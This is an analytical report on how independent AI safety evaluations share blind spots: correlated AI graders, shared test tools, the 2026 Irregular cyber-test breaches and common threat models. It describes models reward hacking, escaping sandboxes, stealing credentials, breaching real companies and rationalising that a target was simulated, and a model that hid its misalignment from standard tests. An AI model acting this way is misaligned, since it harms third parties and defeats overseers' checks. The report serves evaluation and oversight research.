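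These summaries come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which reports a more direct test of AI graders. Kohli, who works at Apple, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 2,000 pairs of sentences, 1,000 from each of two collections, and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct. The models also chose the likelier of two explanations for 1,000 items from a third collection, and the better of two AI answers for 1,000 items from RewardBench.

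| Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes out of 9 | Panel correct | Best single model correct | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better AI answer (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

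The third column uses the same formula as the earlier calculation of how many independent testers a panel is worth. A majority vote of all nine models was no better than the best single model, to within a fraction of a point, and was worse on three of the four tasks. But testers need the right answers to know which model is best, and they usually don't have them.

Unanimous labels were also wrong much more often than they would have been if the models had erred independently. On the first task, all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels, or about one in 11, were wrong. With independent errors, the rate would have been about one in 5,000. In over half of the mistakes on items that all nine models got wrong, the model labeled the pair a contradiction and the human majority did not.

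Using a rival company's model did very little to reduce shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most closely correlated errors, followed by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a correlation of 0.59. Together with the two models' error rates, this implies that GPT-4o was also wrong on about 77 per cent of the pairs that Claude got wrong, compared with 35 per cent if their errors had been independent. A developer that graded with Claude and an outside tester that graded with GPT-4o would therefore have made mostly the same errors, despite using different suppliers.

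Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All but one of the more complex ways of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent. The other method was unstable, doing better on one task and worse on another.

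The size of that gap depends on the baseline, as Jo and colleagues' work would suggest. Kohli adjusted for item difficulty, but he measured it by how much people disagreed about each item. An item can be easy for people but hard for every language model, so a baseline built on the models' own results would probably explain more of the agreement, without making the panel any more reliable.

For comparison with people, he simulated ten human annotators by drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100. He estimated that the ten are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, and took this as a sign that the problem is specific to AI judges. But annotators simulated this way cannot share habits, so all of their correlation comes from some items being harder than others, which is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how much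 value a panel loses to difficulty alone, at least for people. Real groups of annotators with the same training might do worse.

None of Kohli's tasks involved judging whether an AI agent had behaved dangerously, and he says that correlations may differ for open-ended work. Most of the models were well behind the newest ones by late 2026. His figures are therefore a warning about what to measure, but 0.39 is not a reliable estimate of the correlation between a developer's safety graders and a tester's.

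Faults in work that is hard to check are a particular worry. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models often barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade. It also describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as less well aligned in practice than Anthropic's published assessments suggested. This is one user's impression, but AI graders are badly placed to notice such faults because the work looks good enough to pass.

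A different kind of check may help more than another AI judge. The elmerdata blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, written with the help of AI tools, describes an August 2026 paper by Yang Shu that added a program's test results to a panel of AI judges. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases where the panel was split and did not change elsewhere. If this result holds up, running the code helps a lot when the judges disagree, but it would not have corrected the 29 unanimous mistakes.

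### Searching the records

People also use AI tools to help decide which parts of a record to read after a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

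Meridian's Scout and Transluce's Docent are built to search evaluation records, and both connect to Inspect. If a developer and an outside tester use the same tool with the same instructions, they will read similar passages and leave similar ones unread. If somebody keeps the full records, people can search them again later with a different question. Faults in the scenarios are harder to repair, because the records won't contain behaviour that no scenario brought out.

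### A badly misaligned model that looked well behaved

In 2026, Anthropic described an experiment with a model it called Hacker-Opus. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for its results. Models sometimes learn to cheat instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic normally tries hard to prevent this, but for the experiment it trained a large model in 80 environments from its real training where it knew models could cheat.

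After the model learned to cheat in training, it broke out of its isolated environment in simulated hacking tests, stole credentials, and attacked both internal systems and those of outside organisations to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on building biological weapons. Its reasoning placed heavy weight on getting a high score. A version from before the training in cheating never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

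But the model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to please. One of the researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests of alignment that anything was wrong. Anthropic did not blame Petri in particular, but Petri is a standard part of its assessments of Claude models, so the result is relevant to tests of that kind.

An outside tester who ran the same scenarios with the same tool would almost certainly have missed the problem too. The model behaved well when a scenario offered no score to win, and it would have done so whether Anthropic or an outside tester ran the scenario.

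The UK institute's improvements might not have helped either. They make a simulation look like ordinary work, to catch a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test, but a visible grader brought out Hacker-Opus's worst behaviour. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes a grader rewards, and reports that early versions of several leading models reason explicitly about this. A tester who hides every sign of a grader may remove the cue that such a model responds to.

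The institute's scenarios were also about sabotaging safety research, and Anthropic found no evidence that Hacker-Opus did that. A perfect grader would therefore have correctly given it a clean result, but that result would not have shown that the model was willing to attack other organisations' computers.

The UK institute's hacking tests would have been more likely to expose Hacker-Opus, because they have a clear goal and a score, and the institute had already caught models cheating in them. One of the simulations in which Hacker-Opus misbehaved was based on incidents the institute had reported, and another on the break-in at Hugging Face. So the ideas for the simulations that exposed the model came partly from outside Anthropic. But those ideas came from real incidents, and Anthropic's researchers had a large advantage over any outside tester because they knew what they had trained the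 model to do.

Greater access might also help. Charnock and colleagues note that in most outside tests, the tester can only send the model messages and read its replies. Anthropic has built another test model, with a hidden objective, that withstood this sort of testing. The Hacker-Opus researcher thought the field would need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings. Results are better on easier cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an automated auditor five models, including three saboteurs that nobody had trained to hide what they were doing. Together, the person and the auditor identified all three without accusing the two innocent models.

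Anthropic made Hacker-Opus deliberately, and every attack took place in a simulation. It is good evidence that a model can be dangerous in one kind of situation and look fine in another, but not that any released model is like this. Nobody knows how common such models would be in normal development.

### The case for common tools

Testers have good reasons to use the same software. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research says that its needs overlapped with the institute's and that Inspect had features its own framework lacked. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours. A small organisation that maintains its own harness has to do all that work itself. Developers often give testers only a few days with a new model, and with shared software a small organisation can use that time for testing instead of working on its harness.

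Shared tools also make results comparable. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic used an automated auditing agent, a forerunner of Petri. Anthropic found nothing egregious but did find concerning behaviour from both companies' models in simulations. If each company's models had been tested only with that company's own tests, readers could not have told whether a difference in results came from the models or the tests.

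The UK institute's work is the best argument for open code, because the institute could study Petri, find out why its simulations were unconvincing, replace the weak parts and publish what it had learned. If Petri had been closed, the institute would have had to trust Anthropic's version or build its own tool from scratch. Petri's third version addresses the same weakness in a similar way, with an optional add-on for running tests with a model's real instructions and software.

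Anthropic handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as neutral. The transfer stops Anthropic from quietly weakening a future version. But Meridian received Petri with the scenarios and scoring criteria that Anthropic had developed, and changing the owner does not by itself add scenarios that nobody at Anthropic thought of. Meridian is now responsible for Petri and Scout, and jointly responsible for Inspect, so a mistake there could affect several layers of a test at once.

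Open code also exposes some faults better than others. Hundreds of users will run into a crash, and some will report or fix it. A missing scenario is harder to spot because it doesn't inconvenience anyone. Users can add their own scenarios, as the institute did, but only after noticing that one is missing.

### When reuse becomes a loss

In the earlier example, a developer misses 20 of a model's 100 faults. If it misses ten because its grader cannot recognise them as faults and the other ten because its scenarios never bring them out, a tester who borrows both the scenarios and the grader finds none of the 20. A tester who keeps the grader but writes equally good, independent scenarios finds about nine, all from the second group. That is a little over half of the 16 calculated earlier for a tester whose misses were fully independent. More scenarios will never reveal the ten faults that the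 grader cannot recognise.

Borrowing the harness does much less harm in this example, unless a bug in it hides some of the faults, and a tester who writes a bad harness to stay independent could easily do more harm than good. Most outside testers therefore clearly gain from using Inspect. Borrowing scenarios and graders helps when the aim is to check a developer's reported results or compare two models. It is a loss when the aim is to find faults the developer missed and the tester could have made its own scenarios and graders, even less polished ones.

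## The 2026 cyber test breaches at a contractor used by several developers

A contractor can supply competing developers with entire tests, including the computers they run on. The security company Irregular tested models for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2026, models from all four broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests, because test environments that should have been sealed were connected to the internet.

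The July break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause from these incidents. It began in OpenAI's own internal evaluations, where the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In Irregular's tests, the internet connection was already open, so the models had no such controls to get around.

### What happened, and when

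The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against simulated targets. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access data in a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the employer and failed to notice that it matched a real web domain. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real site.

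The earliest known incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Three more incidents with Claude models followed from April. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies. In early July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information at another organisation and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). OpenAI has described its incident without dating it.

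The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into real systems, at three organisations. In four of them, Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, code that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company. In the sixth, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead.

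The public learned of these events in a different order. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described its models' attack on a real site during Irregular's tests and noted that this was separate from the Hugging Face incident. Meta confirmed its case the next day. Google confirmed the May incidents only on 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because they did no damage, and it compared them to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them.

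Irregular wrote in August that all the disclosures came from the same underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection explains all three Claude incidents, while the matching name explains only the attack on the namesake company. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. He also noted that Irregular's post gave no dates and nothing an outside reader could check.

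### What each side took for granted

Anthropic attributed the cause to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and to a "misconfiguration" that neither company had known about. Both companies may have thought that the test was sealed when Irregular had set it up wrongly. Alternatively, Irregular may have thought internet access was part of the test while the developer thought it was off, and each wrongly assumed that the other agreed.

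Most on-the-record statements fit the first version. OpenAI wrote that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", and blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The second version rests mainly on an unnamed source quoted by Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, who said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. This left it ambiguous how each side expected "typically internet-enabled evaluations" to run, the source said. Irregular's promise to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings", also fits the second version. The two versions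 may be true of different tests.

Neither Irregular nor Anthropic checked whether the test machine could reach the internet before the first run, which they could have done by trying to open an outside web page from it. Irregular relied on its own configuration, and Anthropic relied on Irregular. Anthropic accepts that careful checks beforehand, by either company, would have helped. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such precautions "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

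The developers then passed the false belief on to the models. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 recognized that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was not, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. A model can be a last safeguard if it stops when it notices something wrong, but the prompt had given Claude a reason to ignore what it noticed. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it had internet access.

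### Why months of runs raised no alarm

Irregular's explanation is that the breaches were rare and hard to spot. They happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The logs of a hacking test are full of hostile activity because the model has been told to hack, and ordinary monitoring software flags nearly all of it. Irregular also had little time, since it typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer and delivers the results in 48 to 72 hours.

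The numbers support part of this. A person reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of Anthropic's six runs, which no tester could do in three days.

But the argument applies only to the breaches. Irregular has explained convincingly why it did not see the attacks, but its explanation for missing the open connection that made them possible is much less convincing. The connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, whether or not the model used it, so one attempt to connect would have revealed it.

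The transcripts also contained plain statements that something was wrong. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on anyway. Google says Gemini stopped when it realised that it had reached real companies. Searching the transcripts for remarks about whether the target was real could have turned up this evidence from April or May, but people who are sure that a test is sealed have little reason to do so.

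Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute had a comparable problem that summer but noticed it much sooner. On 25 July it began a cyber evaluation with internet access deliberately enabled. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It found 19 unsanctioned events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. The institute had also made a mistake by not telling the models what they could and couldn't use the internet for. But it knew the connection was open, so it had a reason to watch the traffic. The comparison is not entirely fair to Irregular, because the institute's test began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had given everyone in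 the field reason to be alert.

### How one disclosure led to the others

OpenAI disclosed that break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day, halted all its cyber evaluations, and had identified all three incidents by the following day. The records had been available for months, but Anthropic had lacked a reason to search them for such cases.

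Anthropic then told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month. OpenAI's own disclosure had started the chain of events through which it learned about its models' behaviour. It is not clear when Irregular would otherwise have found the problem.

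Anthropic's search also missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It found the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR had not discovered anything at that point, but preparing material for an outsider led Anthropic to recheck work it had considered complete. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

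### One supplier or one assumption

The incidents involve two separate problems. A mistake at a shared contractor affects every developer that uses it, and a contractor and customer that make the same assumption don't check each other. Either problem can occur without the other. A contractor with only one customer could have left the connection open, and nobody would have noticed if the customer trusted it. A contractor with four customers could have made the same mistake but heard about it within a week if one of them had tested the connection.

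| Developer | How it learned of the breach | Did the fault come from the shared supplier? | Did both sides assume the test was sealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own records | Yes | Well supported: Anthropic says that neither company knew of the open connection |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it | Yes | Probably: OpenAI says the test was meant to be isolated, but not whether it checked |
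| Meta | Irregular notified affected developers | Yes | Unclear: Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Irregular told it | Yes | Unclear: Irregular says the model was not supposed to get online, and Google has said little about its own checks |

The evidence for a shared supplier is strong in every case, because the developers name Irregular or describe the environment as a contractor's, and Irregular confirms a common cause. Only Anthropic's case has strong evidence of a shared assumption. Meta's statement, as given in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributes the error to Irregular. A Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) includes a question about whether Meta's own containment and monitoring were adequate, but this is not evidence of what Meta believed or checked.

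Anthropic's emphasis also shifted. In July it wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who saw only the second would think the supplier had made a mistake and might not ask why Anthropic missed it.

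Each of the contractor's four customers should have had a chance to catch its error. If each had independently had a 50% chance of testing the connection, there would have been a 15 in 16 chance that at least one did. None seems to have raised the problem before late July. Perhaps they shared a habit of trusting a contractor's environment, or perhaps such checks were rare everywhere. One episode isn't enough to tell which, for the same reason that Jo and colleagues found excess agreement hard to measure.

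Using several contractors would limit how many developers one mistake can reach, but each customer would still be exposed if it trusted its contractor as Anthropic trusted Irregular. A customer that tests the connection itself no longer relies on the contractor's assumption about it, even if it keeps the same contractor. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts usually define the targets and stop conditions on the assumption that the environment works as both sides think it does. If that assumption is wrong, even a correctly written contract can fail to prevent a breach.

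A shared supplier also has advantages. Once Irregular understood the problem, it could warn every affected customer within days and fix the fault for all of them at once, whereas four separate contractors with the same fault might each have had to discover it. But one supplier's choices also affect every customer's results. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. While the cutoff lasts, its tests could underestimate the hacking ability of every customer's models.

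### Whether the test results still stand

These incidents don't show that Irregular's findings about the models were wrong. The shared error concerned the test environment, and a contractor can be mistaken about whether a machine is online and still correctly measure how well a model hacks. Six runs out of 141,006 are also too few to change an average score noticeably.

In other runs, a model might have used the open connection to get help without attacking anyone, which would probably have raised its score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not address this in their accounts of the incidents. To find out, Irregular would have to identify every run with an open connection and compare the scores with those from sealed runs of the same test. Even if the open runs scored higher, their scores might be a better guide to what a model could do for a real attacker.

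Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July account, only the newest stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, since the three faced different situations. Irregular thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model's hacking ability, because the site with the matching name was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it.

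## Threat models shared by developers and testers

Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that a test machine was offline, and either could have found the mistake by trying to open a web page on it. There is no check that simple for a shared belief about which dangers to test for. If a developer and an outside tester both leave a danger out of their threat models, neither will write tasks for it, and better software or more candid staff won't correct the omission.

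### From a harm to a set of tasks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company derives tests from the harms it fears, most clearly for biological weapons. OpenAI starts from what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then describes a route to that harm, such as terrorists without state backing making a known biological agent.

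The route leads to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make the harm meaningfully more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice real help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could do the whole job itself if connected to laboratory equipment.

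Experts then write tasks for five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, including questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence from slower studies, such as laboratory trials or an outside assessment.

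Each choice limits the ones after it. If the feared attacker were a small team of chemists instead of a novice, the threshold and the tasks would change. OpenAI also treats biological and chemical weapons as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both, because biological threats could do more damage. A model much better at chemistry than biology might therefore get too low a rating. An outside tester who adopted the same indicator would repeat the error, even with new questions.

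Settling the threshold early helps because a developer then cannot easily move it once the results are in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written almost the same description into its framework 17 months earlier.

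### Which dangers get onto the list

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with 2021, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company needs some rule like this to decide where to use expensive tests, but two of these five criteria can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its size.

OpenAI's main list covers only dangers that can be measured and whose harm would be immediate or irremediable. In 2025 it put several others on a second list, for research, because nobody could yet measure them rigorously or because they mattered mainly by weakening other protections. These included a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to perform differently in safety tests than in real use, and to undermine its safeguards. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable excludes damage that builds up slowly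 and could in principle be repaired, however large it becomes.

A framework's definitions affect which risks it covers. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it from the second, arguing that it mostly needs society-level solutions and does not meet the definition of severe harm. The company kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to study persuasive models outside the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the second version, with some praising its clearer categories. OpenAI then listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal obligations, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework, which omits manipulation, the foundation of its approach.

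By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The table compares the 2025 list with three others. Anthropic's list comes from a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the company proposed to Congress, and it is narrower than the company's own safety work. The METR (2025) list comes from a template that developers can adapt as their safety framework. The last column lists what METR says its evaluation research focuses on.

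| Danger | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's draft bill | METR's template for developers | METR's own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Named | Main category | Not a stated focus |
| Chemical weapons | Tracked, with biological tests as the indicator | Not named | Main category | Not a stated focus |
| Cyber attack | Tracked | Named | Main category | Partly, through hacking tasks |
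| Automated AI research | Tracked | Not named | Not a main category | Central |
| Loss of control | On the research list | Named | Main category | Central |
| Manipulation | Dropped | Not named | Main category | Not a stated focus |
| Everyday failures in workplaces and public services | Outside the framework | Not named | Not a main category | Not a stated focus |

Other testers mostly work on the same categories of threat. The UK institute tests models for hacking and the sabotage of safety research, Apollo Research tests whether they deceive people, and SecureBio tests them on biology. Developers and several outside testers therefore all study cyber attack and loss of control. They give everyday failures very little attention, at least in this kind of testing.

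Matching headings can make threat models look more alike than they are. The UK institute asked whether a model working as a research assistant would spoil safety research, while METR asked whether agents could run inside a company without permission. Both questions are about loss of control, but a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The developer also influences which of these dangers an outsider examines in its models. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it decides one of its tracked categories deserves deeper testing. In September 2026 it announced a broader plan, described in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Outsiders would assess OpenAI's safety arguments and safeguards, test abilities in its existing risk categories, and investigate serious cases of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI wants both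 sides to define and agree on each request in advance. It also says the access should help outsiders find risks it has overlooked. That will be difficult if the agreed request covers only risks OpenAI has already named.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a similar structure. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) then assessed that argument. A reviewer can find a false premise or a missing step in such an argument, and can disagree with its conclusion. But Anthropic had chosen sabotage as the subject, so other kinds of danger would have been outside the review.

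### Who wrote the shared ideas first

Testers helped shape the list of threats. METR's founders chose to test for self-replication because they were worried about it, and OpenAI's 2025 research list includes the same ability. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published a post on "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer commits to hold back a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability until its safeguards are adequate. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* linked to that post. METR says it has also advised developers on writing such policies.

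Developers also borrow from each other. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Meta's with partly inspiring its five criteria, and notes that two of OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's. METR then analysed what twelve published policies had in common. METR (2025) updated its template that November, drawing mainly on the European code and secondarily on this analysis and a Californian law. An idea could therefore start at METR, enter several developers' policies, appear in METR's analysis as a common element, and reach another developer through the template.

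After METR and a developer have shared threat models a few times, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may be repeating one judgement that neither has checked recently. Both could then overlook the same threats, and it matters little which of them made the judgement first.

Regulation is another source of shared threat models. The four risks in OpenAI's governance framework are also the four main categories in METR's template: cyber attack, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control and harmful manipulation. They match most likely because both documents follow the European code. METR states that the template does not represent what it would recommend without a regulatory requirement, and that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. Still, an omission in the code could spread to everyone who follows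 it, as the FAA's assumption about pilots' reaction times did.

### The complaint about catastrophic risk

Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation should not centre on catastrophic risk, because this promotes "a developer-defined evaluation agenda" over harms that already exist and happen more often. One of their examples is Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

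Kalkar and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between whom an evaluator examines and whose decisions the evidence is meant to help. A test of a model's knowledge of pathogens helps a developer or a government decide about its release, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether the same model will rank job applicants fairly. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Many people therefore need evidence for decisions like the employer's. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine reliability, accessibility, effects on work and services, and who benefits and who is left worse off.

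A hiring model that marks people down for career gaps caused by illness could pass every test in OpenAI's framework and every test METR runs, and the results would be correct. The fault would also be hard to find from inside the developer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisations that use a model hold the information about what happens in real use, and that often nobody collects it. Even an embedded assessor with an employee's access at Anthropic might have no record of a rejected applicant.

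The argument is strong on what current tests neglect, but "developer-defined" only partly explains why. METR helped write the agenda, and legislators have adopted it. Of the eight American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list, three focus on catastrophic risk. These are the three that target the largest developers or their models, which supports the complaint about frontier testing. But Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state decide which harms to cover, and an Ohio bill leaves that choice to evaluators.

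Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations in the evaluation field, and those organisations would presumably have more work if the field's scope grew. That doesn't make them wrong, and METR and the developers have interests in the present scope too.

The neglect of everyday harm also differs from the blind spots in earlier sections, such as an engineer forgetting that an angle can be 180 degrees, because the people responsible know about it. OpenAI states that it set a high bar deliberately, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. People can see that decision and argue with it. Over time, however, deliberate neglect becomes a blind spot too. If testers train and recruit for catastrophic risks for ten years, few of them will recognise an unfamiliar everyday failure.

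Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, rather than have evaluators choose which dangers to consider. This is partly to calm fears that evaluators would impose their own ideology. An evaluator would still write its own plan for each test, naming the question, the methods and the people affected. This arrangement limits the influence of a single tester's preoccupations, but an omission by the legislature can also affect every test.

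### Writing the tasks and deciding what counts as harm

Adan and colleagues show why inviting people from elsewhere to add tasks, an obvious remedy, may achieve less than it seems to. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, along with the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. For each, they asked who set the rules, who only contributed tasks or data, and who controlled the computers, funding and access to models.

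Africans led the design of eight of the twelve projects. They also fully controlled the resources in only two of those, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of how well models detect sentiment. Projects designed by Africans did not always rethink which harms to consider. Uhura, a benchmark from an African research community, tested models in African languages with questions translated from English. Any danger left out of the English questions would also be missing from a faithful translation.

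The joint tests had a similar division of labour. In a multilingual exercise in early 2025, the institutes discussed categories of harm together. Singapore's institute then ran all the tests in ten languages, wrote the guide for the people labelling the answers, and built the scoring tool. Kenya's institute labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. One problem was that models would give partial harmful instructions despite adding a disclaimer.

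The scoring rules matter so much because they can hide a model's failures even when testers add tasks that cover a new danger. If the rules had counted any answer with a disclaimer as safe, Kenya's institute could have added a hundred tasks about mobile-money fraud, and a model that gave half the instructions followed by a warning would have passed every one.

Kenya wrote its own tasks on fraud for the next exercise. Only one other institute outside the leadership added new tasks. This exercise was the only one of the three African multilingual safety projects to introduce risks defined from African experience. Contributing tasks can therefore widen a threat model, even when the lead institutes, here Singapore and the UK, keep control of the categories of harm and the scoring.

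Lack of money does not fully explain which institutes ran models. Canada is a rich country, but its institute and Kenya's are the only two not documented as having run models in any of the three exercises, while Australia's ran its own tests in two. In a fetal ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans to researchers in Barcelona, who analyzed them on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals could have afforded the card, but they lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation.

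Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not distinguish an undocumented role from one that did not exist. Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. The finding that evaluators without their own resources were less independent is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They did not measure how many faults each arrangement missed.

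No AI developer led the joint tests, which affects what the study can show about shared threat models. Kenya's institute took its categories of harm from other governments' institutes. A tester can be entirely independent of developers and still use a threat model that others developed.

### When agreement is a good sign

Defenders of the common list have three replies. The simplest is that people agree because the evidence supports the same conclusions. This is convincing for cyber attacks, where the evidence is enough to explain testers' worry without a theory of shared culture. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that in 2026 the model helped to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Several developers'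 models also broke into real organisations that year.

Researchers find more evidence of the dangers they look for. Hacking is relatively easy to score, since a program can check whether an attack worked. Manipulation and slow harm in workplaces are much harder to score, so there are fewer results, and that alone can make them look less serious. OpenAI uses measurability as a criterion for choosing which dangers to track, so its list has the same bias.

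The second reply is that the worst harms deserve priority, even if they are unlikely. A one per cent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as a fault that is certain to cause 100, and society may find it much harder to recover from the larger disaster. Littlewood and colleagues recognised that counting faults without weighing them would miss this.

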